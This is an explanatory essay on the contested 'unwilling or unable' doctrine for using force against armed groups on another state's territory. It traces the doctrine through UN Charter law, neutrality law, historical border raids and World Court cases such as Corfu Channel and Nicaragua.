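# The unwilling-or-unable doctrine: force against armed groups on another state's territory

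## What the doctrine claims and the rules it must fit

The unwilling-or-unable doctrine is a contested claim in international law about when one country may use military force inside another. Suppose an armed group in state B shells towns in state A, and B's government either does nothing or sends troops who fail to reach the group's guns. Under the doctrine, A may bomb the group inside B without B's permission. The United States relied on this claim when it began air strikes against the Islamic State group (ISIS) in Syria in 2014. Mexico rejects the doctrine as having no basis in the United Nations Charter, and Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, describes its legal status as unsettled.

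Lawyers call A the victim state and B the territorial state. The armed group, which most legal texts call a "non-state actor", may be a terrorist organisation, a rebel army or some other organised body that uses force and is not a state. The doctrine concerns only whether A may use force in B at all. A separate body of rules, the law of armed conflict, governs which targets A may hit and what care it must take of civilians. A must obey those rules even when its decision to use force was lawful.

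### The claim, condition by condition

Deeks (2012), in *Unwilling or Unable*, set out the doctrine in its basic form. Put in order, and with the Charter's reporting duty added, the conditions are these:

1. The group has carried out an armed attack on the victim state from outside that state's territory.
2. The threat continues. Deeks assumes a group that is ready to strike again. Self-defence exists to stop attacks, and force purely as punishment is unlawful.
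3. The territorial state has not consented to the victim state's use of force.
4. The territorial state is unwilling or unable to suppress the threat itself.
5. The victim state's force is necessary and proportionate.
6. The victim state immediately reports what it has done to the UN Security Council, in what lawyers call an Article 51 letter.

If B is both willing and able to deal with the group, A may not strike, and the job falls to B.

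A makes these judgements itself, at least at first. Deeks points out that the Charter lets a state defend itself until the Security Council has acted, and that during this period nobody else can decide whether B is unwilling or unable. Other states and the Council judge the decision afterwards.

### The ban on force and the grounds for using it abroad

The doctrine must fit the 1945 Charter of the United Nations, a treaty that binds almost every state. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state" or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Lawyers generally accept three grounds on which a state may nevertheless use force on another's territory.

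One is authorisation by the Security Council. Once the Council determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it may take military action under Article 42. In practice it authorises willing states to act for it. A could ask for such an authorisation, but the decision would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members could block it.

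A also doesn't need the doctrine if B consents to the force, for example by inviting A's aircraft in. According to the International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018), force with valid consent does not breach Article 2(4), so consent is not really an exception to the ban.

The remaining exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" for any UN member that suffers an armed attack. "Collective" means that other states may help the victim, normally at its request. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace and security. In the International Law Association's view, a resolution that merely condemned the shelling would not end the right, since A would still need to defend itself. Article 51 also requires states to report measures taken in self-defence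 to the Council. A state that fails to report does not lose its right, but the failure can count as evidence that it was not acting in self-defence.

Supporters of the doctrine argue that self-defence, properly understood, already permits force against an armed group inside a state that is unwilling or unable to stop the group's attacks. They do not propose a new exception to Article 2(4).

### Armed attack, necessity and the other basic terms

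Article 51 does not define an armed attack. The International Court of Justice reserves the term for the gravest uses of force, which it distinguishes from lesser ones by their scale and effects. The International Law Association sets a fairly low threshold in practice, which most uses of force likely to cause casualties or significant property damage would meet. Shelling towns would very probably qualify, but occasional single rockets are a harder case. Some lawyers treat a series of such incidents as one attack, an approach for which the Association found some support but no clear acceptance. Lawyers have also long disagreed about whether a state may use force before it is attacked. Deeks wrote that most states and scholars accept self-defence against an imminent attack. Six years later, the Association found growing support for that view but no clear majority.

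Necessity means that nothing short of force would stop the attacks. Normally A must consider diplomacy or sanctions first, unless an attack is already under way and talks would plainly be futile. The doctrine applies when the group is on another state's territory, which complicates the inquiry. According to Deeks, A must then judge both whether the attack calls for force against the group and whether, given conditions in B, B will deal with the group instead. Egan (2016), in *International Law, Legal Diplomacy, and the Counter-ISIL Campaign*, a speech given as legal adviser to the US State Department, drew the same distinction between an "against whom" question and a "where" question. A state may have the right to fight a group but not to fight it in a particular country. In the American view, A may fight the group in B only if B consents or is unwilling or unable to deal with the group itself.

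Proportionality limits A to the force it needs to end the attack and the threat of another. That force need not match the scale of the attack. The International Law Association treats the amount of force needed as part of necessity, and would also have A weigh the harm its force does against its defensive aim. If all the shelling comes from one camp in a border valley, a strike on the camp may well be proportionate. Seizing B's airports hundreds of kilometres away would be much harder to justify.

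Attribution is the legal step that turns private conduct into the conduct of a state. The usual standards come from articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. As Tsagourias sets them out, the group's attack counts as B's own in any of these situations:

- the group acted on B's instructions, or under its direction or control;
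- the group exercised governmental powers because B's authorities were absent or had failed;
- B afterwards acknowledged the attack and adopted it as its own.

A government that merely looks away meets none of them.

B may still be breaking a different rule, the duty of due diligence, which requires each state to take reasonable steps to keep its territory from becoming a source of harm to others. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024), a restatement prepared with a group of experts, describes a duty to prevent armed groups from using a state's territory as a base for hostile operations against other states. The UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states likewise forbids a state to acquiesce in organised activities on its territory that are aimed at terrorist acts elsewhere. If B breaches this duty,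 it is legally responsible to A, but as Tsagourias stresses, proving that responsibility does not establish that A has a right to use force.

### An attacker in one place, a sovereign in the same place

When one state invades another, the defender fights the state that attacked it. In the case of A and B, an armed group attacked A, but A's bombs fall on B's territory. Deeks observes that such groups almost always attack from a state with which the victim has no conflict.

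A must justify to B any force it uses inside B without B's consent, even if every bomb hits the group and A neither wants B's land nor seeks to topple its government. The International Law Association rejects the argument that such force is not "against" B's territorial integrity. The delegates who drafted the Charter in San Francisco added the words about territory and independence to reassure weaker states, and they wanted a ban without loopholes.

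How much B can complain depends on why the group is still there. An unwilling state could act but chooses not to. It may shelter the group or find it convenient to leave the group alone, and in most such cases it breaches its duty of due diligence. If it gives the group enough support, it may also fall under Article 3(g) of the General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression, which covers a state that sends an armed group to attack another state or has "substantial involvement" in the group's attack. Such a state has itself committed the attack, and A may direct its defence at the state as well as the group. Tsagourias complains that nobody has settled where unwillingness ends and substantial involvement begins, since money, training and toleration could all count towards either.

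An unable state wants to remove the group but cannot. Egan's clearest example is a government that has lost or abandoned effective control of the area from which the group operates. Due diligence is a duty to make reasonable efforts, and a poor state with a small army may make them and still fail to stop the group. As Tsagourias notes, inability is not always a wrongful act. The doctrine would therefore let A bomb the territory of a state that has broken no rule.

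Deeks considers three of the rules that states could have adopted instead of the doctrine. The table shows when each would let A use force in B after an armed attack by the group.

| Rule | B helps the group attack | B could stop the group but does not try | B tries and fails | B is effectively stopping the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force wherever the attack came from | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
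| Force only if B helped | Yes | No | No | No |
| Force only if B lacked due diligence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unwilling-or-unable doctrine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Deeks rejects the most permissive rule because the attacked state would use force where other means might work, and because its forces could accidentally clash with the territorial state's if it never had to consult that state. Deeks thinks a rule that allowed force only when the territorial state had helped the group would be too strict, and that states under attack would ignore it. Deeks finds the due-diligence rule more reasonable, but it would bar the attacked state from using force as long as the territorial state made an honest effort to stop the group, even a useless one.

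The doctrine and the due-diligence rule differ only over a state that tries to stop an armed group and fails. That case gives A a reason to want the doctrine, since shells from a weak state kill as many people as shells from a hostile one, and gives B a reason to fear it. Deeks does not claim to have settled the choice. She assumes that states already regard unwilling-or-unable as the right test, which critics of the doctrine deny.

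### Who can commit an armed attack?

Before anyone reaches the state of B's army, there is a prior dispute about Article 51. Deeks sorts the scholars into three camps.

**Only states can commit armed attacks.** On this reading, the Charter's drafters wrote rules for a world of states, and perhaps could not imagine a private group strong enough to make a state respond with force. A would have to treat the shelling as a crime and press B to deal with it.

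**An armed group's attack can trigger the right of self-defence only if it is attributable to a state.** This comes close to the states-only reading, because attribution makes the attack legally the state's own. Graham lists France, Brazil and the African Union (in its 2024 common position) among those who take this view, though France is prepared to treat a group that behaves like a state, as ISIS did, as if it were one. The African Union reasons that Article 2(4) bans force only between states, so the exceptions to the ban also apply only between states. Some statements by the International Court also support this view. Tsagourias objects that the standards for attribution are so narrow that most victims of armed groups would have no right to defend themselves.

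**On one reading, an armed group can commit an armed attack whether or not a state is behind it.** Supporters point first to the wording of Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack "against" a UN member but does not specify who must carry it out, as Graham stresses. They also appeal to the article's purpose, since a state needs protection from an attack whatever its source. Deeks and the International Law Association both lean toward this reading, though the Association acknowledges that the issue is still open.

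The doctrine cannot apply on the states-only reading. It is almost redundant on the attribution reading, because if the group's attack is attributable to B, then B is the attacker and A does not need to ask whether B is also unwilling or unable. The doctrine is needed only if groups can commit armed attacks in their own right. That reading settles Egan's "against whom" question but not the "where" question. Someone could consistently hold that the group has committed an armed attack on A, and that A still may not bomb it in B without B's consent.

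### Two ways the doctrine could be law

No treaty contains the words "unwilling or unable" as a condition for using force in self-defence. The doctrine is therefore law only if the UN Charter, correctly interpreted, includes it or if customary international law does.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Later practice also counts if it establishes that the parties agree on what the treaty means, and the drafting records can help where doubt remains. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on wording and purpose in a 2019 decision that Tsagourias quotes. It found that the text of Article 51 neither rules out non-state attackers nor absolutely forbids defensive measures that affect the state where they are based. In the court's view, the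 article's purpose is to keep states capable of defending themselves until the Security Council acts. The court called this reading at least "tenable" but did not go as far as calling it correct. Mexico draws the opposite conclusion from the text, which contains no condition about unwilling or unable states. It argues that the drafters kept the article narrow on purpose.

Custom is unwritten law that arises from a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, their belief that the law requires or permits what they do. A's air strike is a piece of practice. If A's Article 51 letter claims a legal right to strike because B was unable to act, the letter is evidence of A's *opinio juris*. Other states may endorse the claim or protest, and a rule becomes custom only if acceptance of it is general enough. Brunnée and Toope (2017), in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, ask whether a few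 powerful and determined states can change custom in this way by themselves.

Lawfare's *“Unwilling or Unable” in the Legal Adviser's ASIL Speech*, a commentary on Egan's speech, records a frequent criticism of the doctrine, that states have a history of striking groups abroad but there is little *opinio juris* to support it. State practice and *opinio juris* are easy to confuse. A letter in which A claims self-defence against the group, without mentioning B's conduct, supports the view that groups can commit armed attacks but gives much less support to the unwilling-or-unable test. If B had quietly agreed to the strike, the episode is no precedent for force without consent. Other governments that do not react may agree with A's legal claim, or may only want to avoid a quarrel with A.

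## Origins in the law of neutrality and in border raids, 1758 to 1945

The idea that a state can lose the protection of its border by failing to police it is much older than the UN Charter. Deeks traces it to the law of neutrality, which governs relations between states at war (belligerents) and states that stay out of the war (neutrals). She argues that governments later applied it to raids on rebels, bandits and other armed groups. Kevin Heller, her most direct critic, disputes the extension to armed groups, but not that the rule existed between states at war.

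### What a neutral owes, and what happens when it fails

Suppose states A and C are at war and B is neutral. C's troops slip into B to regroup and plan to attack A from there. Under the 1907 Hague Convention V, a treaty on neutrality in land war, B's territory is inviolable. Neither A nor C may move troops or munitions across it or recruit fighters there. B must not tolerate such acts, and if C commits them anyway, B must act against C, by force if necessary. Under Article 10, a neutral that resists a violation by force does not commit a hostile act, so B can fire on C's troops without joining A's war.

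B again has a duty of due diligence. According to Deeks, a neutral that uses the means at its disposal has met this duty even if the intruders defeat its army. That is fair to B but leaves A with an enemy force behind a border that A is not allowed to cross.

No treaty set out what a state could do when its enemies used a neighbour's territory, so legal writers filled the gap. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that a neighbour should not let a defeated enemy army recover on its land and wait for a chance to attack again. If the neighbour allowed this, "he warrants me in pursuing them into his territory". Vattel added that nations too weak to make others respect their territory also see it entered in this way. His account covers, in substance, both the unwilling and the unable state, though he was writing about a beaten army in the middle of a war.

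Later writers agreed on the outcome but differed about its legal character. J. M. Spaight wrote in 1911 that where the neutral "cannot or will not" enforce its rights, the belligerent is "fully entitled" to act. The 1952 edition of Lassa Oppenheim's treatise was more guarded, saying that a belligerent whose enemy exploits neutral territory to its "vital disadvantage" must be "excused" if it violates that territory's neutrality too. A belligerent that is entitled to act does the neutral no wrong, whereas an excuse suggests that it does commit a wrong, which the neutral should tolerate.

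Military manuals took up the rule after the Second World War. Under the US Army's 1956 manual, if a neutral is "unable, or fail[s] for any reason" to stop one belligerent's intrusion, the other "may be justified" in attacking the enemy there. Canada's 2001 manual uses the phrase "unwilling or unable" and lets the injured belligerent either attack the enemy on neutral territory or demand compensation from the neutral. The 2004 British manual also contains a version of the rule.

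Neither Vattel nor the American and Canadian manuals, as Deeks quotes them, require A to warn B first. Some scholars would at least require that the intrusion actually harm A, and the naval lawyer Robert Tucker thought in 1955 that A should normally have demanded redress without success. The fullest set of limits comes from the San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare that a group of experts completed in 1995. If a belligerent is misusing neutral waters, its opponent must proceed as follows:

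1. It notifies the neutral of the violation.
2. It gives the neutral a reasonable time to end it.
3. If the violation continues, it may use force only where the violation seriously and immediately threatens its security.
4. It must have no feasible and timely alternative.
5. It may use only the force strictly necessary to meet that threat.

The experts were not writing on behalf of governments, but Britain adopted their version in its 2004 manual. Britain had done something similar in 1940, when the German auxiliary ship *Altmark* was carrying British prisoners through Norwegian waters. Before boarding the ship to free them, Britain asked Norway to bring it into Bergen and investigate.

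### Benghazi, November 2026

States still argue about neutrality when a war reaches a third country. On 22 November 2026, Ukrainian naval drones attacked two Russian vessels at the eastern Libyan city of Benghazi. According to Stefan Talmon's *Even the “Good Guys” Do Not Always Get Everything Right* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the drones reportedly sank the warship *Merkury* while it was taking on fuel and supplies in the naval port, and damaged the cargo ship *Angara*, anchored outside. Two Libyan soldiers reportedly died of their injuries. The internationally recognised government in Tripoli and the rival authorities who control Benghazi both condemned the attack as a violation of Libyan sovereignty.

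Ukraine's foreign minister called the attack a legitimate act of self-defence, according to gCaptain's *Ukraine Insists Attack on Russian Ships in Libya was Self-Defense* (2026). Meduza's *Ukraine invokes U.N. Charter in defense of its strike on Russian warship* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesman denying that Ukraine was spreading the war or dragging anyone into it. Ihor Semyvolos, a Ukrainian specialist on the Middle East, argued in 24 Канал's *Чи мала Україна право бити по кораблю в Лівії* (2026) that a Russian warship is a lawful target however far it is from the front, but he referred readers to maritime lawyers on the other legal questions. Talmon agrees that the warship was a lawful target, but that does not settle Libya's complaint, which was about where Ukraine attacked it.

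On that point the specialists disagreed with Ukraine. Talmon relies on Hague Convention XIII, the 1907 treaty on neutrality at sea, which binds both Ukraine and Russia and in principle forbids hostilities in neutral waters. Schmitt and McLaughlin (2026), in *Sinking a Warship in a Neutral Port*, likewise thought the strongest conclusion was that the attack violated the law of neutrality, as an attack anywhere in Libya's territorial sea would have done. Some lawyers doubt that a victim of unlawful aggression owes neutrals all the old duties. Talmon acknowledges this but notes that several states, most prominently Switzerland, treat neutrality law as still in force and have invoked it in this war. Two months before the attack, *Naval warfare* (2026), from the Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law, had also recommended respect for maritime neutrality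 to stop wars from spreading.

The exception for a failing neutral could have helped Ukraine only if Russia was misusing the port. A neutral may not let a belligerent use its harbours as a base for naval operations, but in Talmon's reading it may let a warship refuel and take on supplies. If the *Merkury* was only doing that, Libya had no violation to stop and the exception would not apply. If Benghazi was a Russian naval base, Tripoli would be close to a textbook case of an unable neutral, since it does not control that coast. Even then, the San Remo experts' conditions would have required Ukraine to warn Libya and wait, unless the experts relaxed them.

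Either side in a war can invoke the exception. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in April 2026 two Libyan officials alleged that Ukrainian forces were operating from western Libya under a covert deal and had used Libyan territory to strike a Russian tanker. If the officials were right, Russia could make the same complaint about western Libya.

### The *Caroline*, 1837

All the states in these cases were either at war or neutral in someone else's war. Deeks connects these cases to armed groups through domestic statutes. Britain and the United States made it a crime to prepare a military expedition against a friendly country from their soil, in peacetime as well as in war. People called these statutes "neutrality laws", even though they also applied when there was no war.

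Deeks's main example is the *Caroline*. In 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada were using American territory as a staging ground, and the steamer *Caroline* carried them across the Niagara River. British troops crossed to the American side, set the ship on fire and destroyed it. Lawyers mostly remember the diplomatic exchange that followed for its formula on when a state may strike before it is attacked. Deeks reads the exchange as a dispute about whether the United States was unwilling or unable to control its border.

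Good evidence supports her reading. The British had told New York's governor what the *Caroline* was doing and received no reply. They complained that their protests had been "wholly ineffectual" and that an American militia regiment on a nearby island had looked on while shots were fired from there. One American official had admitted to a British counterpart that local feeling favoured the rebels and that violations of the neutrality laws might become hard to prevent.

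The United States answered that it had such laws, with severe penalties, and was trying to enforce them. It also pointed out that neither country could keep an effective force on every mile of such a long border, or suppress every outbreak in a day. The argument matters for any weak state accused of inability, because it means a government can do its job and still sometimes fail.

Abraham Sofaer, a former legal adviser to the State Department, concluded in 2003 that both governments accepted a right to pre-empt attacks when necessary. In his account, they differed mainly over whether the United States was "either unable or unwilling" to stop the rebels. The phrase is Sofaer's. The point appears in the letters that Deeks quotes, but not as a general test. The governments closed the matter in 1842, after Britain expressed regret, and never agreed on who was right about the border. The *Caroline*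 is therefore stronger evidence that the question mattered to both sides than that they had agreed on a rule.

### Florida and Mexico

An earlier case contains the wording closest to that of the test. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson, fighting the Seminole, seized towns in Florida, which then belonged to Spain. He gave notice that the United States would return them once Spain sent commanders and a force "able and willing" to meet its obligations and restrain the Seminole. The United States also took Amelia Island, off Florida's Atlantic coast, arguing that Spain was not exercising control over it. In 1819 Spain agreed to cede all of Florida to the United States.

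The United States complained about Mexico for most of the nineteenth century. In 1877 the Secretary of War ordered the general commanding in Texas to seek the cooperation of local Mexican authorities against raiders, and to warn them that if Mexico went on neglecting its duty to suppress the raids, "that duty will devolve upon this Government" and American troops might have to cross the border. A modern legal adviser would recognise this sequence of request, warning and force. Two decades earlier, President James Buchanan had gone much further, arguing that the Mexican frontier was in a "state of anarchy and violence" and proposing a temporary American protectorate over the north of Chihuahua and Sonora. The claim that a neighbour cannot govern its territory does not itself limit the response, so it can be used to support an occupation as well as a brief pursuit.

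In 1916 President Woodrow Wilson sent troops into Mexico after the revolutionary leader Pancho Villa. This expedition is the best known, but it is weaker evidence for the doctrine than it looks because the United States relied at least partly on consent. The US government cited its "repeated requests" to the Mexican authorities, and it also said the troops went in under an agreement with Mexico's de facto government. That government's leader, Venustiano Carranza, later disputed the agreement and denounced the incursion.

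### Does this history give the test a pedigree?

Deeks thinks the doctrine's origins in neutrality law count in its favor. She cites the legal scholar Thomas Franck's idea that states comply more readily with rules that have deep roots, and adds that an old rule may reflect the accumulated wisdom of many governments. She also argues that the same interests are at stake under neutrality law and the modern doctrine. Neutral states and territorial states want to keep foreign fighting off their soil. States facing attacks from that soil want the attacks to stop, preferably without clashing with the host state or doing work that it ought to do.

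Her appendix lists 39 cases in which a state used force abroad, without consent, against an armed group or a third state. Twelve of them began before 1945.

| Date | State using force | Where | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1817–18 | United States | Spanish Florida | Seminole |
| 1836 | United States | Mexico | Indian tribes |
| 1837 | United Kingdom | United States | Canadian rebels (*Caroline*) |
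| 1856–78 | United States | Mexico | Indian tribes and bandits |
| 1877 | United Kingdom | Honduras | Mexican bandits |
| 1915 | United Kingdom | Chile | German warship *Dresden* |
| 1916–19 | United States | Mexico | Pancho Villa |
| 1921 | Russia | Romania | White Guard forces |
| 1921–29 | Russia | Chinese Mongolia | White Guard forces |
| 1933 | Colombia | Peru | Peruvian armed band |
| 1939 | United Kingdom | Uruguay | German warship *Graf Spee* |
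| 1940 | United Kingdom | Norway | German ship *Altmark* |

The three cases involving German ships are ordinary neutrality disputes, which leaves nine about armed groups. Of the twelve, Deeks marks only the *Caroline* as a case in which the state using force specifically invoked the test or something close to it. The next case marked this way, Israel's operations in Lebanon, began in 1978. The marking may be too strict, since Jackson's notice and the 1877 order both come close to the idea. Even so, a gap of 140 years counts against a claim that the doctrine descends continuously from the early cases.

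Heller replied to Deeks in *Ashley Deeks’ Problematic Defense of the “Unwilling or Unable” Test*, published on Opinio Juris while her article was still forthcoming. He points out that neutrality law applies only to armed conflicts between recognised belligerents. Deeks concedes that it does not directly govern force against armed groups and relies on an analogy. Heller considers this concession decisive because an analogy can give a reason to think the test is a sensible rule, but cannot make it law.

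Heller also rejects the attempt to make the connection through domestic statutes. The British and American neutrality laws count as state practice, but he argues that they are not *opinio juris* because neither country claimed that international law required it to pass them. He quotes an American attorney general who explained in 1895 that the laws were meant to prevent offences against friendly powers whether or not those powers were at war. The quotation shows that the laws went further than the law of neutrality, but not quite that Congress regarded the extension as optional, which Heller needs to show. His argument about the unwilling-or-unable test itself is stronger, because Deeks acknowledges in a footnote that she found no case in which a state clearly said it followed the test out of legal obligation.

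One commenter under Heller's post argued that the doctrine has an older foundation. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century lawyers, the commenter said, assumed that a state must not let its territory be used to harm others, and the neutrality statutes reflected that duty. A breach gave the injured state just cause for reprisals or war. This makes a decent case that the duty to restrain armed groups is old. But the raids are difficult to use as precedents, because a breach of duty could then justify war, and under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter it no longer can. Deeks answers that the Charter preserved an "inherent" right of self-defence, and with it the custom of the time. That answer works only if the raids were self-defence in the legal sense, rather than reprisals or the looser "self-preservation" that some nineteenth-century writers invoked.

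The custom also rests largely on the practice of the United States and Britain, one or the other of which used force in nine of the twelve early cases. Seven of the cases took place in Latin America. Deeks drew her evidence mainly from the explanations of states that used force, partly because few records survive of how others reacted before 1945, and she accepts that this biases the results towards those states. The bias also weakens her finding that no state rejected the test. Latin American governments had been rejecting its premise for some time. In 1933 they secured a treaty at Montevideo, which the United States signed with a reservation, declaring that no state has the right to intervene in the internal or external affairs of another.

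## The UN Charter, the World Court and the attacks of 11 September, 1945 to 2006

In 1945 the UN Charter took away the remedy that many nineteenth-century governments had claimed against a neighbour that failed to police its border, but the neighbour's duty to do so remained. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, often called the World Court, had to decide what that duty required in its first case between two states.

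### Corfu Channel: a duty that others may not enforce

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, the *Saumarez* and the *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters in a channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The British navy had earlier swept the channel and found it clear. Three weeks later British minesweepers discovered a newly laid minefield there. Britain accused Yugoslav warships of laying it with Albania's connivance. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice found that the evidence did not reach the certainty required for such a serious charge, and the minelayers remained unknown.

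Albania was responsible all the same, because it had known about the mines. The judges held that a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A government that knew nothing would not have breached this duty, and much of the judgment therefore concerns how to prove knowledge. Control over a territory alone neither shows that the government knew what happened there nor shifts the burden of proof. But a foreign state can rarely investigate inside that territory, so it may rely on inferences, provided they leave no room for reasonable doubt.

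The inferences against Albania were strong. Its forces had watched the channel closely, and a coastal battery had fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours and passed about 500 metres from the shore. The Court's experts sent a blacked-out motor vessel past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers there clearly saw and heard it. Albanian lookouts had reported the approaching warships almost two hours before the first mine exploded, but nobody warned the ships. The judges held, by eleven votes to five, that Albania was responsible and owed compensation.

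The duty required Albania only to give a warning, which any government with a radio could have done. The judges therefore did not have to decide what a government owes its neighbours when it knows of a danger but lacks the means to deal with it.

The second half of the case was about the British navy's sweep of the channel for mines in November 1946, carried out against Albania's express wishes with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by. Britain said it had to secure the mines as evidence before anyone could remove them, and also described the operation as self-protection or self-help. The judges unanimously rejected both arguments. They called the alleged right of intervention "the manifestation of a policy of force" and warned that in practice it would belong only to the most powerful states. They accepted Albania's complete failure to carry out its duties as an extenuating circumstance,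 but still found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty.

This is a serious obstacle to the argument that a state loses the protection of its border simply by breaching its duty of due diligence. It is less of an obstacle to the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, which also requires an armed attack and a continuing threat. Britain was collecting evidence and did not claim to be stopping an attack.

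### Article 3(g) and the states that send armed groups

Albania had kept quiet about mines laid by someone else, but during the Cold War governments more often recruited, armed or sheltered fighters and then denied any part in what they did. States disagreed about when such help made the government itself an aggressor, which was one of the main reasons the UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) took 24 years to negotiate.

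Article 3 of the Definition lists acts that qualify as aggression, such as invasion, bombardment and blockade. Paragraph (g) adds the case in which a state, or someone acting for it, sends irregular fighters or mercenaries whose attacks on another state are as grave as the other acts on the list. The paragraph ends with the words "or its substantial involvement therein".

The wording of the Definition of Aggression was a compromise. Six states, including the United States and Britain, wanted it to cover any state that organised, supported or directed armed bands, while thirteen small and middle powers wanted to leave out indirect force. Under the thirteen powers' draft, a state facing foreign-backed irregulars could take reasonable steps to protect itself, but could not use force in self-defence against the government behind them. According to a UN introductory note by Wilmshurst, *Definition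 of Aggression*, negotiators reached agreement by narrowing the text to "sending" groups, rather than organising and supporting them.

"Substantial involvement" stayed in the text undefined. "Therein" could refer to the sending or to the attack, so it is unclear what the state must be involved in. Tsagourias takes "substantial involvement" to mean assistance that enables the attack. On either reading of "therein", it is hard to count a government that merely failed to stop a group as substantially involved.

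Article 3(f) supports the same reading. It covers a state that lets *another state* use its territory to commit aggression against a third, but no paragraph covers a state that lets an armed group do so. The omission is suggestive but not conclusive, because the list is not exhaustive and Article 6 provides that the Definition does not alter the Charter's rules on when force is lawful. The General Assembly also wrote the Definition as guidance for the Security Council, which has hardly ever used it.

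### Nicaragua: why arming rebels is not an armed attack

Article 3(g) owes most of its legal importance to a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. In 1979 the Sandinistas led the overthrow of Nicaragua's president, Anastasio Somoza. By 1981 the United States had turned against the new government, which it accused of supplying arms to guerrillas in El Salvador. It began to support the contras, Nicaraguans who were fighting the Sandinistas. Nicaragua also accused people paid by the United States of mining its ports, and it sued in 1984. The United States argued that it was acting in collective self-defence, and withdrew in January 1985 after losing on jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice continued without it and decided the case in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Because of an American reservation about multilateral treaties,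 the Court applied customary international law instead of the Charter.

The American defence depended on whether Nicaragua had committed an armed attack on El Salvador by helping the guerrillas. The International Court of Justice (1986) accepted that Article 3(g) reflects customary international law. A state that sends armed bands across a border therefore commits an armed attack if the same operation by regular troops would count as one because of its scale and effects. A "mere frontier incident" is not enough. But the court held that helping rebels through "the provision of weapons or logistical or other support" is not an armed attack.

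Such help to rebels may still be illegal, as a threat or use of force or as intervention in another country's affairs. The state the rebels are fighting may respond with proportionate countermeasures, but its allies are not allowed to respond with force. Under the judgment, only the graver kinds of illegal force permit force in return, and arming rebels without sending them is not one of those kinds.

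Two judges objected strongly. One of them, Stephen Schwebel, an American who had helped negotiate the Definition of Aggression, argued that the majority had ignored the words "substantial involvement". In his view, Nicaragua had given the Salvadoran insurgents arms, training, command facilities and sanctuary, and had moved their leaders back and forth. He wrote that even if providing weapons and supplies alone was not an armed attack, all of this together was. He did not think El Salvador needed to prove that the insurgents were Nicaragua's agents. He also complained that the majority's reasoning resembled the draft of the thirteen powers, which the General Assembly had not adopted.

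His best debating point was that Nicaragua seemed to agree with him, since it had maintained in its written argument against the United States that a state uses force when it acts through armed groups. But most of the passages he quoted from that argument concern the *use of force* under Article 2(4), and the majority accepted that arming rebels may amount to that. He and the majority disagreed about the narrower term "armed attack", on which his evidence is thinner. It does include a 1963 passage by Ian Brownlie, one of Nicaragua's lawyers in the case. Brownlie had thought it conceivable that a general campaign by powerful bands, with the obvious complicity of the government whose territory they used, would be an armed attack.

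Robert Jennings, the British judge, agreed with the majority that merely providing arms is not an armed attack. But he thought they went "much too far" in saying the same of arms combined with logistical and other support, since logistics covers moving, lodging and supplying an army. The Charter's drafters had expected the UN to deploy its own forces, and it never did. Jennings worried that if the law also defined self-defence narrowly, a state might face violence that it could not lawfully answer and that nobody else would stop. He found this "neither realistic nor just". The same worry lies behind most later arguments for the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, although Jennings was writing about governments that help rebels, not ones that fail to control them.

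Under the judgment, supplying weapons to a group does not make its attacks the supplier's own. Tolerating the group can hardly do so, then, and trying and failing to defeat it certainly cannot. In those cases, a victim state has to argue that the group itself committed the armed attack. In *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, Brunnée and Toope read the judgment as ruling out that argument too, because it allows self-defence only against attacks by a state or attributable to one. The key passage is less categorical. It describes what an armed attack *includes*, and the judges were not considering a group that had no state behind it.

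### What states claimed when they struck groups abroad, 1978 to 2002

In the 1986 judgment, the judges also explained how to interpret state practice. They wrote that if states have treated conduct that conflicts with a rule as a breach, it should generally count as a breach and not as a sign of an emerging rule. A state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule, they wrote, confirms the rule. The attacking state's claims and other governments' responses are therefore the most important facts about a cross-border strike.

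Israel made the claim first and most clearly. In March 1978 it sent troops into southern Lebanon against the Palestine Liberation Organisation (PLO), which was attacking Israel from there. In a statement to the Security Council, quoted by Deeks, Israel borrowed a passage from the British lawyer J. E. S. Fawcett. Fawcett had written that if the authorities are "either unable or unwilling to control and restrain" armed bands, intervention is justifiable under Article 51 as long as its only aim is to remove or destroy their bases.

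Two days later the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 425 (1978)* by twelve votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia abstaining and China not taking part. The United States had introduced the text, which called for strict respect for Lebanon's territorial integrity, sovereignty and political independence, and called on Israel to cease its military action. The Jewish news agency JTA reported in *UN Security Council Resolution Introduced by U.S. Calls on Israel to Cease* that Israel's ambassador called the text inadequate and criticised its failure to condemn PLO terrorism.

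The Council recognized that Lebanon was unable to control its south, and it sought to help the government do so. It created a peacekeeping force, UNIFIL, and the American ambassador said the force's mission would end when peace had returned and the Lebanese government had established its authority in the area.

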